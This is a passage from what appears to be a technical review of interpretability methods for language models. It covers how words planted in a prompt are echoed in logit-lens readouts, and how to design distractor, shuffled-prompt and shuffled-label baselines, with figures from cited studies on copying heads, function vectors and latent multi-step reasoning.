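where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the sentence before $y_i$. The sentence became more likely even when it was false, and the effect also appeared with statements of opinion based on the World Values Survey. For factual statements, the average change in six models was 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times more likely. Over a sentence of six tokens, this multiplies to a factor of about 180,000.

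This measure probably includes ordinary sequence copying. It scores each token given the earlier tokens of the sentence, so an induction head can match "Paris is part of" to its earlier occurrence and predict "France". The result for a sentence therefore can't be compared directly with the rise for a single random word.

The effect generally became weaker in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the change for opinion statements fell from 3.91 per token at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. The effect grew slightly with model size only for false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

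Liu and Chu also looked for heads that matter across different kinds of fact. They listed heads separately for each of 16 kinds and kept those that appeared on at least half of the lists, which left 2% to 4% of all heads. Turning off these shared heads reduced the average change from 2.02 to 1.11, while turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Turning off the heads listed for each kind of fact reduced it to 0.05, but also lowered accuracy on questions without a context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. Some of the mechanism is common to many kinds of fact, but about half of the effect remains when only the shared heads are off.

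### Choosing and placing the distractor

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) studies copying and recall with a dataset that is a good model for planting words. Each planted word replaces a correct answer and comes from either the same category or a different one. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, a ridge in Antarctica, the planted word might be "Americas" (same category) or "Dublin" (different category). The word appears once in a sentence about the ridge and once in an unrelated sentence, such as one about gardening in Dublin. The researchers aimed for 12 to 16 words per sentence, sampled both popular and obscure subjects, and tested prompts with the question before and after the context.

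An experimenter has to make similar choices:

1. **Category.** A distractor from the target's category, such as "beetle" for "spider", is a closer substitute for a leaked target. One from another category, such as "calculator", is less likely to rise because of its meaning.
2. **Frequency and length.** The distractor should match the target in both, as a foil does. A rare word can rise a hundredfold and still rank low, while a common one may start near the top.
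3. **Position.** The distractor should be where a leaked target might have been, for example among the answers of the demonstrations. The readout should come from the same position as in the main experiment and not from the distractor's own token, where a lens may simply show the input.
4. **Repeats.** One occurrence is the natural starting point. To judge a prompt that mentioned its target three times, the distractor should also appear three times, because repetition may strengthen the echo and gives induction heads a pattern to continue.
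5. **Neighbouring words.** The words just before the distractor should differ from those just before the answer. Otherwise, an induction head can use the match to copy the distractor.

Niu and colleagues compared each context with no context, so their figures include any effect of having extra text before the question. A single random word adds only a token or two, but a sentence adds more. Comparing with a neutral filler of equal length avoids this problem. For "Calculator. The animal that spins webs is the", the filler version could begin with "Umbrella", provided both words have the same number of tokens.

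Each word can then serve as the filler for the other. Let $c_1$ be the prompt with "calculator" and $c_2$ the one with "umbrella", and let $S$ be a logit or log probability:

$$D = [S_{\mathrm{calculator}}(c_1) - S_{\mathrm{umbrella}}(c_1)] - [S_{\mathrm{calculator}}(c_2) - S_{\mathrm{umbrella}}(c_2)]$$

Any effect of length raises both words equally and cancels within each bracket. A fixed preference for one of the words also cancels, as in the paired difference for foils. $D$ is therefore the echo of "calculator" plus the echo of "umbrella", and $D/2$ is their average.

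A small number of trials can miss an echo. If the planted word never reaches the top ten in 50 independent trials, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ trials).

### Why the echo of one word doesn't predict another's

Echo depends on the word and the question, so subtracting the echo of "calculator" from the score of "spider" is not a reliable correction for a prompt that contains "spider". Niu and colleagues found that related contexts raised logits in Llama-3.1-8B by averages ranging from 0.58 for the outside colours of fruit to 5.73 for the tools used in a task. Even random words rose by between 2.46 and 5.67, depending on the kind of question. The fruit colours may have had less room to rise because they scored highly without the context, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the names of constellations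 also started high and rose by 3.60.

Model size changes the effect too, and in opposite directions for different contexts. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the rise in the distractor's logit in seven Cerebras-GPT models, an older family with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters:

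| Context | Rise at 111 million | Rise at 13 billion | Exponent $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

According to these fits, doubling a model's size lowers the counterfactual effect by about 20% and raises the random effect by about 16%. Six Pythia models showed the same trends. Testing the smallest Cerebras-GPT model with a random word would have seriously underestimated the effect of a false statement, but in the largest model the two effects were almost equal.

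These studies use "counterfactual" in different ways. Niu and colleagues use it for a false statement about something other than the question's subject, such as the colour of bananas when the question is about mangoes. Kukreja and colleagues use it for a false answer to the question itself, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich". Liu and Chu also used false statements about the question's subject, but found that the effect grew slightly with model size instead of shrinking. They scored whole sentences and tested mostly newer models, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Many of the related and counterfactual contexts in the Cerebras-GPT study also repeat the question's wording, so induction heads may have contributed to those results, and the random words are better evidence on echo alone.

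A distractor from the target's category is a closer match but has a drawback, because it also primes meaning. Planting "beetle" may make animals in general more likely, including "spider". Scoring words that are not in the prompt helps to separate this from echo:

| Planted word | Scored word | What a rise would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| calculator | calculator | Mostly echo |
| beetle | beetle | Echo and priming of animals |
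| beetle | lizard | Priming of animals |
| beetle | spider | Priming of animals or of the answer |

If "beetle" rises by 4 and "lizard" by 1, about 3 of the 4 probably comes from echoing. This is only an estimate, because "beetle" may prime its own meaning more strongly than it primes "lizard".

The most direct way to estimate how much the model echoes a target word is to plant that word in a prompt that has a different answer, as in "Spider. The animal that gives wool is the". This is the comparison $S_{01} - S_{00}$ from the first section. Because the question changes, it still can't measure exactly how much the model echoes "spider" in a question about spiders.

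### Heads that suppress copied words

Some heads work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, described one in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. The head is in one of the last layers, and its effect has three steps:

1. Earlier layers begin to predict a word that is already in the prompt. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head's attention goes back to the earlier "love".
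3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

By their measure, this accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of the behaviour in Pythia models. It is still unclear how much the behaviour matters in current models.

An output measurement therefore shows only the echo that remains after suppression. A planted word can rank high in a middle layer and low in the output, so a low echo rate at the output doesn't mean that a middle-layer readout is free of echo. The experimenter should measure the distractor in the same layer and at the same position as the target.

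Suppression also makes it harder to estimate echo by subtraction, because this kind of head acts on words that earlier layers already predict. "Spider" is a likely answer to the spider question, so the head may suppress it more than "calculator". Suppression can also distort tests that disable heads, because disabling a head that copies a word leaves the suppressing head with less to suppress, and the word's score falls less than expected. In one task, this reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the model's compensation after researchers disabled three copying heads.

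### Telling a model not to use a word

An instruction meant to prevent an echo, such as "do not use the word spider", puts the word into the prompt. Rana tested such instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer chat model, with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. One version of each prompt only asked for the answer, and the other also forbade it by name. Rana sampled 16 responses to each prompt that forbade the answer, 40,000 in all.

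The model was more likely to break the rule when the forbidden word was already a likely answer. The word appeared in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. For the remaining analyses, a prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

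The logit lens barely showed the forbidden word before layer 22. Successes and failures diverged between layer 22 and layer 27, the last layer. Among words that had been likely answers, the final probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. In layer 27, the MLP raised the word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. To test whether the late layers carried the instruction's effect, Rana replaced their states at the answer position with states from the prompt without the instruction. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures.

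Attention to the forbidden word did not explain the failures. The model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

In most of these failures, the model seems to have known the answer and not suppressed it enough, rather than echoed the instruction. Echo is most plausible in the 62 failures where the word had been unlikely before the instruction, which raised its probability by 0.41 on average. That average is partly a selection effect, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word ends up likely. The study also has no version that mentions the word without forbidding it, so it can't separate the effect of the mention from that of the prohibition. Either way, an instruction that names the target makes the prompt fail the absence check.

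### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani and colleagues changed models' internal states to switch the models between copying a planted answer and recalling the real one. They took the average state for planted words in unrelated sentences and subtracted the average for the same words in sentences about the question's subject. Adding a multiple of this difference should push a model towards recall, and subtracting it should push it towards copying.

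In Gemma2-2B, subtracting 3 times the difference was enough to induce copying. This worked at the planted word, the subject or the last token, and had little effect on fluency. Restoring recall required adding 30 times the difference, which made the text much less fluent and worked only at the planted word. At the last token, the addition seemed to come after the computation that favored the context over recall.

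"Easier" here refers to the strength and place of the intervention, not its success rate. At these strengths, recall peaked at 66% on one set of questions, while copying reached only 34%. All three models in the study were small, and both effects were weaker in the smallest. The prompts also included an instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may have made copying easier to trigger. Within these limits, the asymmetry is a reason to remove the target from the prompt rather than try to suppress copying afterwards.

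### When the model repeats the whole prompt

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, September 2026) uses the term "echo rate" differently, in a study of small chat models that answer by repeating the prompt. An answer counts as an echo if it begins with the entire prompt or with at least 40% of its tokens. An ordinary answer that reuses a word from the prompt doesn't count.

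Most models rarely produced repetition, even on prompts chosen or generated to provoke it. With ordinary random sampling, the repetition rates on the two prompt sets were 0.08% and 0.01% for Qwen3.5 4B, and 1.0% and 9.0% for Gemma 3n E4B. Repetition was often more common when the model always chose its most likely token. SmolLM2 1.7B then repeated 12.5% of the prompts in the second set, and a compressed version repeated 15.4%.

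Copying heads seem to sustain the repetition once it begins. The researchers took prompts that had not caused repetition in their screening tests and forced Gemma to start its answer with the prompt's first five tokens. Gemma then continued copying in 40% of its answers. In a separate test on the prompts that provoke repetition, they turned off the 16 heads with the highest scores on the standard test for induction heads. Gemma's repetition rate across both sets fell from 5.0% to zero, while turning off 16 random heads left it at 4.7%.

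A model that scores zero on this measure may still echo single words. Even if it never repeats its prompt, planting a word there can make that word a hundred times more likely, which may be enough to move it into the list in a lens readout.

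## Using shuffled prompts as a baseline

A lens score of 12 for "spider" on the web-spinning prompt is hard to interpret without knowing how "spider" scores when the clues are absent. Planting a distractor measures echo, but a word can also score high because of a loose association, the prompt's format or a bias in the lens. To estimate these influences with a *shuffled baseline*, the experimenter permutes the words, the labels or the pairing of prompts with targets, then repeats the measurement and compares the results.

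Papers use the word "shuffled" for four different controls:

| What changes places | What stays | What disappears | What a high score after shuffling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | The vocabulary, with its echo and loose associations | Word order and sentence structure | The words are enough in any order |
| The labels of the demonstrations | The format, the inputs and the label words | The link between each input and its label | The model didn't need correct examples |
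| The targets of different prompts | Natural prompts and the same set of targets | The link between a prompt and its answer | Category, format, frequency or lens bias favours the target |
| The order of items in the context | All the content | The tie between an item and its position | The effect doesn't depend on one particular order |

### Shuffling the words of the prompt

A shuffled version of the spider prompt might read "webs that the spins animal is the". Leaving "is the" at the end helps because the readout comes from the last position and these words cue the model to predict a noun. The experimenter should shuffle whole words before tokenizing, since shuffling tokens would also break up longer words.

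If "spider" still ranks first after the words are shuffled, its association with "webs", "spins" and "animal" is enough to produce it. This undermines a claim that the model understood the description as a sentence, but it doesn't suggest copying, because neither version of the prompt contains "spider".

Two natural prompts with the same words in different orders test the effect of word order more strictly than a shuffled prompt does. "In arithmetic, two to the power of three is" has the answer "eight", and swapping "two" and "three" changes the answer to "nine". An association with the set of words can't favour "eight" in one prompt and "nine" in the other. Few topics have such pairs, so most experimenters have to use shuffled text.

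How much a scrambled prompt destroys depends on the model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, took the reasoning that three models had written for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They shuffled it and had the same model state the answer at once, with the original question intact:

| Accuracy (%) | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
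|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled across the whole text | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| No reasoning | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the three models lost almost no accuracy when the words were in random order. However, the reasoning usually contained the answer. Masking the answer in the unshuffled text lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, so part of the success came from finding a number already in the text. The effect of shuffling also depends on the subject. On programming problems, it cut OLMo's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 27.2%.

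Accuracy fell to almost zero with random words, but this result is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe these words as a sample from the word frequencies of the reasoning. If they sampled from the same piece of reasoning, the random text would have most of the same common words as the shuffled text, often including the answer.

mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models that fill in hidden words, fail almost completely on text with scrambled word order. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), they found the right word 44% and 33% of the time in normal text, but almost never after full scrambling. Scrambling letters instead of words is a weak control for strong models, since GPT-4 could already restore such text almost perfectly in *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023).

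### When scrambled text confuses the model

A model may score low on shuffled text because it needed the word order to find the answer, or because the strange text disrupted its processing in general. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input almost always lowered accuracy, and suggests that models treat such input as unlike their training text.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) provides some evidence that shuffling causes a general disturbance. Wu and Khosla measured the distances between sentences in the internal states of two models, then correlated the two sets of distances. Near the end of the models, the average correlation was 0.47 when both received normal sentences. It was 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, 0.22 when it received scrambled sentences, and 0.21 when it received only the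 content words in random order.

In a separate test, swapping the people in "The president advised the doctor" barely changed the correlation, although it reversed the meaning. The tests used different sentences, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that scrambling has a large effect mainly because it destroys a sentence's form, and much less because it changes who did what. The difference between a normal and a scrambled prompt may therefore overstate how much a model relied on the meaning.

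Scoring foils on both versions helps separate the explanations. If the scores for "spider", "beetle" and "lizard" all fall by the same amount, the shuffled prompt probably no longer favors animal words. If only the score for "spider" falls, word order helped pick it out. The comparison should use the same layer for both versions, because Wu and Khosla found that scrambling had little effect in the first layer and more in the middle ones.

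### Giving the demonstrations other labels

The shuffled prompt "England: Seoul. Korea: Paris. France: London. Japan:" pairs each example country with the wrong capital. It still shows that the inputs are countries and the outputs are capitals, which may be enough for a model that has learned Japan's capital to answer "Tokyo".

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) popularized this point. The researchers tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two methods of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every label with a random one from the set of possible labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the average drop was 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

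Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

Later work has narrowed this conclusion. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are still correct, so the test doesn't fully remove the correct pairing. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored nearly 10 points lower on classification when every label was wrong. On one financial news dataset, even random labels lowered its score by almost 14 points. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes random labels as a test of whether models tolerate noise, which is different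 from testing whether they can learn a new meaning for a label.

*Flipped* labels test whether a model can learn a consistent new rule from the demonstrations, such as labeling every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow the new rule, while small ones kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. GPT-3 models were in between, with accuracy falling to chance but no lower. A large drop after flipping can therefore indicate a more capable model when answers are scored against the original labels. It may also reflect training, since *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakens the ability to follow flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023)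 found that flipping usually made performance significantly worse, so models do respond to how inputs and labels are paired.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) summarises a distinction that fits these results. In *task recognition*, a model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations, which it can do without correct labels. In *task learning*, it learns a pairing of inputs and labels it didn't know from training. Shuffling labels mostly interferes with task learning. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports both in models that process audio. After the researchers gave each recording another recording's label, the models still answered in the right format. They got worse at transcribing speech but recognised emotions about as well as before.

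### Shuffled labels as a baseline for finding attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used shuffled-label prompts to find attention heads that carry information about the demonstrated task. They recorded each head's average output $\bar a$ on correctly labelled prompts, inserted it into a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

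$$\mathrm{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

They then added up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, ten in GPT-J, to form a *function vector*. Adding this vector in an early-middle layer made models perform the task on new prompts. The researchers averaged over six tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation into French, and counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten good demonstrations:

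| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J | GPT-J with function vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5.5 | 57.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Shuffled labels | 39.1 | 90.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

GPT-J did seven times as well with the shuffled prompts as with no demonstrations, although Todd and colleagues call these prompts uninformative. The answers were not in the prompts, so the wrong labels must have helped by showing the format and the kind of answer. A head that carries only the format adds little to a prompt that already shows it, so the method will probably give that head a low score. An experimenter looking for such heads needs prompts without demonstrations as the baseline.

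*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later used the same shuffled-label prompts to score attention heads on 37 tasks. But the vectors don't transfer equally well to every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports unsuccessful attempts to use function vectors to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without demonstrations.

### Where false labels take over

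In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens to find where in a model false labels take effect. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets with up to 40 demonstrations. In their main condition, they consistently gave each class another class's label. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct.

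In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false demonstrations. It then diverged sharply, continuing to rise with correct labels and falling with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. Skipping every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Disabling only the attention heads in those layers raised it almost as much (to 47.6%), while disabling only the MLPs had little effect (38.0%). In GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, skipping late layers raised accuracy by less than three points.

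The researchers traced part of the decline to *false induction heads*, which match inputs of the same class instead of identical tokens. If the demonstrations label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", such a head attends to those labels when it processes "beet" and raises the score of "sport". Disabling five of these heads in GPT-J reduced the gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9%, with only a small loss when the labels were correct. Disabling five random heads had little effect.

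To test whether the labels' meaning mattered, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a dataset of film reviews. When the demonstrations were false, the middle layers did better than chance with the original labels but not with the letters, so they had evidently relied on what "positive" and "negative" mean.

Shuffling a small set of labels leaves the correct one in the prompt, so these prompts are not answer-absent. Contextual entrainment, the boost for any word already seen, should be about equal for labels that occur equally often, so comparing the labels with each other removes most of it. This comparison doesn't remove the effect of copying from similar examples. An attention head that copies the labels of similar inputs will copy the right answer when the demonstrations are correct and a wrong one after shuffling. Accuracy can therefore drop because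 of this change in copying rather than the loss of the rule. Tasks with many possible answers avoid the problem, because the target can be left out of both the correct and the shuffled demonstrations.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed that the set of labels can strongly control the answer. Six models with up to eight billion parameters classified descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. With five nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave 42% to 67% of the probability to those labels and less than 0.2% to "dog". Shuffling keeps the same set of labels, so the labels can matter even when shuffling has little effect.

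With "cat" as the only label, the logit lens still ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly all dog descriptions in layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B. By layer 14, it did so for none. "Dog" was not among the labels, so copying a label can't explain why it ranked higher in the middle layers. Liu concludes that the model finds the right answer and then overrides it. But the test used only descriptions of dogs, and a lens that favoured "dog" over "cat" on every prompt would produce the same result in the middle layers. Applying the lens to the same layers on descriptions of cats would show whether it does.

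### Scoring each target on another item's prompt

That check is a special case of a more general control, which leaves the prompts intact and scores each target word on a prompt with a different answer. This shows how much the category, the format, the word's frequency and the lens raise the target's score. The control needs no extra model runs, because each readout already scores every word in the vocabulary.

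Suppose four prompts about animals have the answers "spider", "bee", "giraffe" and "cow". The scores in this table are invented:

| Prompt | spider | bee | giraffe | cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal that spins webs is the | 12 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| The animal that makes honey is the | 6 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| The animal with the longest neck is the | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| The animal that says moo is the | 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
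| Average on the other three prompts | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

"Cow" has the highest score on its own prompt, but it also scores highest on the others. After subtracting its average there, it gains 7 points, as "giraffe" does, while "spider" gains 8 and "bee" gains 6. With $S_i(p_j)$ as the score of target $i$ on prompt $j$, the average gain over $n$ items is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[S_i(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S_i(p_j)\right]$$

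Here $G = 11.5 - 4.5 = 7$. With only two items, $G$ is half the paired difference $D$ from the section on choosing foils.

The sum leaves out $j = i$ because no target may keep its own prompt. If an experimenter pairs targets and prompts with a random permutation, each of the $n$ targets has a $1/n$ chance of keeping its own prompt, so on average one does, however long the list is. In the example, including these correct pairs raises the expected baseline from 4.5 to 6.25 and shrinks the gain from 7 to 5.25. The error is a quarter of the gain with four items and 1% with a hundred. The experimenter can avoid it by putting the list in random order and then moving every target down one place, or by averaging over all the mismatched pairs.

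The experimenter should not pair a prompt with another prompt's target if both prompts have the same answer, because the pair would still be a match. The experimenter should also check that the target word doesn't appear in the prompt of each new pair. "The animal that traps flies in a web is the" is a valid prompt for "spider" but can't provide a baseline for "fly" because it contains "flies".

How strict the baseline is also depends on the mismatched prompts. If they ask for capitals, "spider" will score low merely because they don't call for an animal, and the gain will include everything that the word "animal" contributes. Even prompts from the same category can't rule out a close association, so foils such as "fly" are still necessary.

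### Averaging over many orders

A word's position in the context affects how strongly a model copies it, which matters when comparing planted distractors or demonstrations. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, isolated this effect by averaging over thousands of random prompts. Each prompt repeated one random token, the anchor, with random tokens in between, and ended with the anchor. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each token that had followed an earlier anchor. Their algorithm draws new tokens for every prompt instead of reordering a fixed set, but it serves the same purpose as shuffling because, on average, no position has likelier tokens than another.

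All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed the anchor. Three of them were state-space or recurrent models, which rely on a running summary of the text. The preferred position varied, with Mistral favouring late occurrences, Falcon-Mamba favouring early ones, and Gemma shifting from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. In 13 of 16 comparisons, disabling the strongest induction heads in the four transformers weakened the effect more than disabling random heads did.

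In a second experiment, the prompt contained five three-token sequences with 200 random tokens between them. All five had the same middle token but different first and last tokens. After the first two tokens of one sequence, most models gave the correct third token the highest probability, averaged over 500 prompts. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma generally did best on sequences near the end of the prompt.

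The prompts were strings of random tokens, so the preferred positions may differ in ordinary text. An experimenter can apply the same idea to demonstrations. Five demonstrations have 120 possible orders, but five prompts are enough to put each demonstration in every position once, if each new prompt moves the first demonstration of the previous one to the end. This balances position but not neighbours, so random orders are better if neighbouring examples might affect each other. Averaging over orders doesn't remove echo, because every order contains the same words.

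### How many shuffles to run

A baseline from a single shuffle is noisy. In the table of animals, there are nine ways to pair every target with another target's prompt, and their average scores range from 3.25 to 5.75. A researcher who tried only one could report a gain as low as 5.75 or as high as 8.25. Scrambled sentences vary too, since a random order can keep "spins webs" together or split it.

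If scores vary between shuffles with a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $m$ independent shuffles has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. With $s = 2$, the standard error is 2 points for one shuffle and 0.4 for 25. For short texts, you can use every order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses all 23 reorderings of its four-unit expressions. Adding shuffles reduces only the noise from shuffling, so it doesn't make up for having few prompts.

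To test how often chance would match the observed result, the experimenter calculates the share of all permutations that score at least as high as the correct pairing. Unlike the baseline, this calculation has to include the correct pairing itself and permutations in which some targets keep their prompts. Four items have 24 permutations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 4%, even when every target scores far above its baseline.

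## Testing whether an absent answer was computed and used

Suppose "spider" is missing from the prompt but outscores its foils and every shuffled baseline in a middle layer. The model probably didn't copy the word, but this result doesn't show that it worked out "spider" on the way to its answer. It may have produced "eight" directly from "webs" through an association learned in training. The tool used to read the model's states may have derived "spider" from traces of the other words. Or the model may have represented the spider without using it to answer. Ruling out these explanations requires better questions, baselines without access to the model's states, and experiments that change those states.

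### Answers that skip the middle step

The *bridge entity* of a two-step question is the unstated answer to its first step. In "The capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands is", the bridge entity is India. A model could identify India and then recall its capital, but it might also skip that step if many travel articles in its training data mention the Taj Mahal and Delhi together.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence for such direct routes from experiments that edit a model's stored knowledge. When researchers change a stored fact, such as the country of a landmark, the answer to the two-step question should change too. If it doesn't, the cause is often a set of "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last. The survey also reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove direct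 shortcuts.

An experimenter can filter out many of these questions in advance:

1. Ask for each fact separately, and keep the question only if the model knows both.
2. Search a large body of text for the first entity and the answer together, and drop pairs that occur together.
3. Delete part of the question. If the model still gives the answer to "The capital of the country is", it may be guessing a common capital.
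4. Report the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning.

Researchers should report results separately for each type of bridge, because an average can hide large differences between types. On questions filtered in this way, the best models of 2024 could usually use a country as the bridge but hardly ever a year.

The text search in step 2 is never complete. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that documents are hard to filter at the scale of a training set, so it is hard to tell how much success comes from memory. The paper instead trains models on invented facts, which no earlier text can have connected. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

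Questions that join unrelated subjects also make a direct association unlikely. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks, for example, which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, which few texts are likely to mention alongside Tesla. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

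Smaller models can struggle even when the prompt supplies the facts. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), six sentences give three people's birth years and say who else was born in the same years, and a seventh asks for one of those years. Guessing among the three gives 33.3% accuracy. After training on a trillion tokens, only the models with eight billion parameters did noticeably better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

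### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

Researchers often look for a middle step with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a value from a model's internal states. They usually apply it where the answer begins, and conclude that the model computed the value if the probe succeeds and didn't if it fails. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested this reasoning on a value that needs no computation, a digit from the question itself.

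The test uses *minimal pairs*, prompts that differ in one token only, so that any later difference in the model's state comes from that token. Shalev Merin made ten versions of each word problem, changing only the last digit of one number. This gave 137 families of prompts from 77 questions. If $h_{f,d}$ is the state at the last prompt token for family $f$ and digit $d$, subtracting the family's average leaves the part that depends on the digit:

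$$\tilde h_{f,d} = h_{f,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{f,d'}$$

A probe that learned from these differences could usually identify the digit in new questions. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, did only slightly better than chance (0.10):

| Model | Minimal-pair accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy after 5,249 training questions | Best ordinary accuracy after 45,249 training questions |
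|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.19 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The two Ouro models are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times. The digit reached the end of the prompt in all four models, but its effect on the state was small compared with the differences between questions.

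The minimal-pair probe also detected irrelevant words. Shalev Merin added a sentence about the benches in a nearby park and varied either their number or their colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the probe identified the digit 96% to 100% of the time and the colour 99% to 100%. The irrelevant number almost never changed the first token of the model's answer, so the probe was detecting the copied digit rather than a partly computed answer.

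If a probe fails to find a value, that is weak evidence that the value is absent. A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model computed the value, because a probe that can read traces of both inputs may be able to add them itself. Minimal pairs show that a token left a trace, but the method needs several versions of each question, so it can't decode a single new prompt.

### Separating a result from its ingredients

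To test whether a model computed a value such as $a+b$, Shalev Merin varied both numbers and kept the rest of the problem fixed. The test compares a probe that reads the model's state with one that gets only the input digits, each encoded separately. The second probe's accuracy is the *copy ceiling*, the most a linear probe could achieve if the state contained only copies of the inputs.

Such a probe adds separate contributions from $a$ and $b$, so it can't determine, for example, whether their sum is even. An odd $a$ makes the sum even only when $b$ is odd. If the probe on the model's state beats the copy ceiling, the model must have combined the two digits.

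The model need not have added the numbers, because a state that mixes $a$ and $b$ in some arbitrary way can make both $a+b$ and $a-b$ readable. *Opening the Black Box* describes models that ignore the order of the numbers in a subtraction, so a model may also respond to the numbers without following the operation. The *operation swap* tests this with pairs of problems that differ only in one phrase, such as "gave her" or "took" before the same number of stickers.

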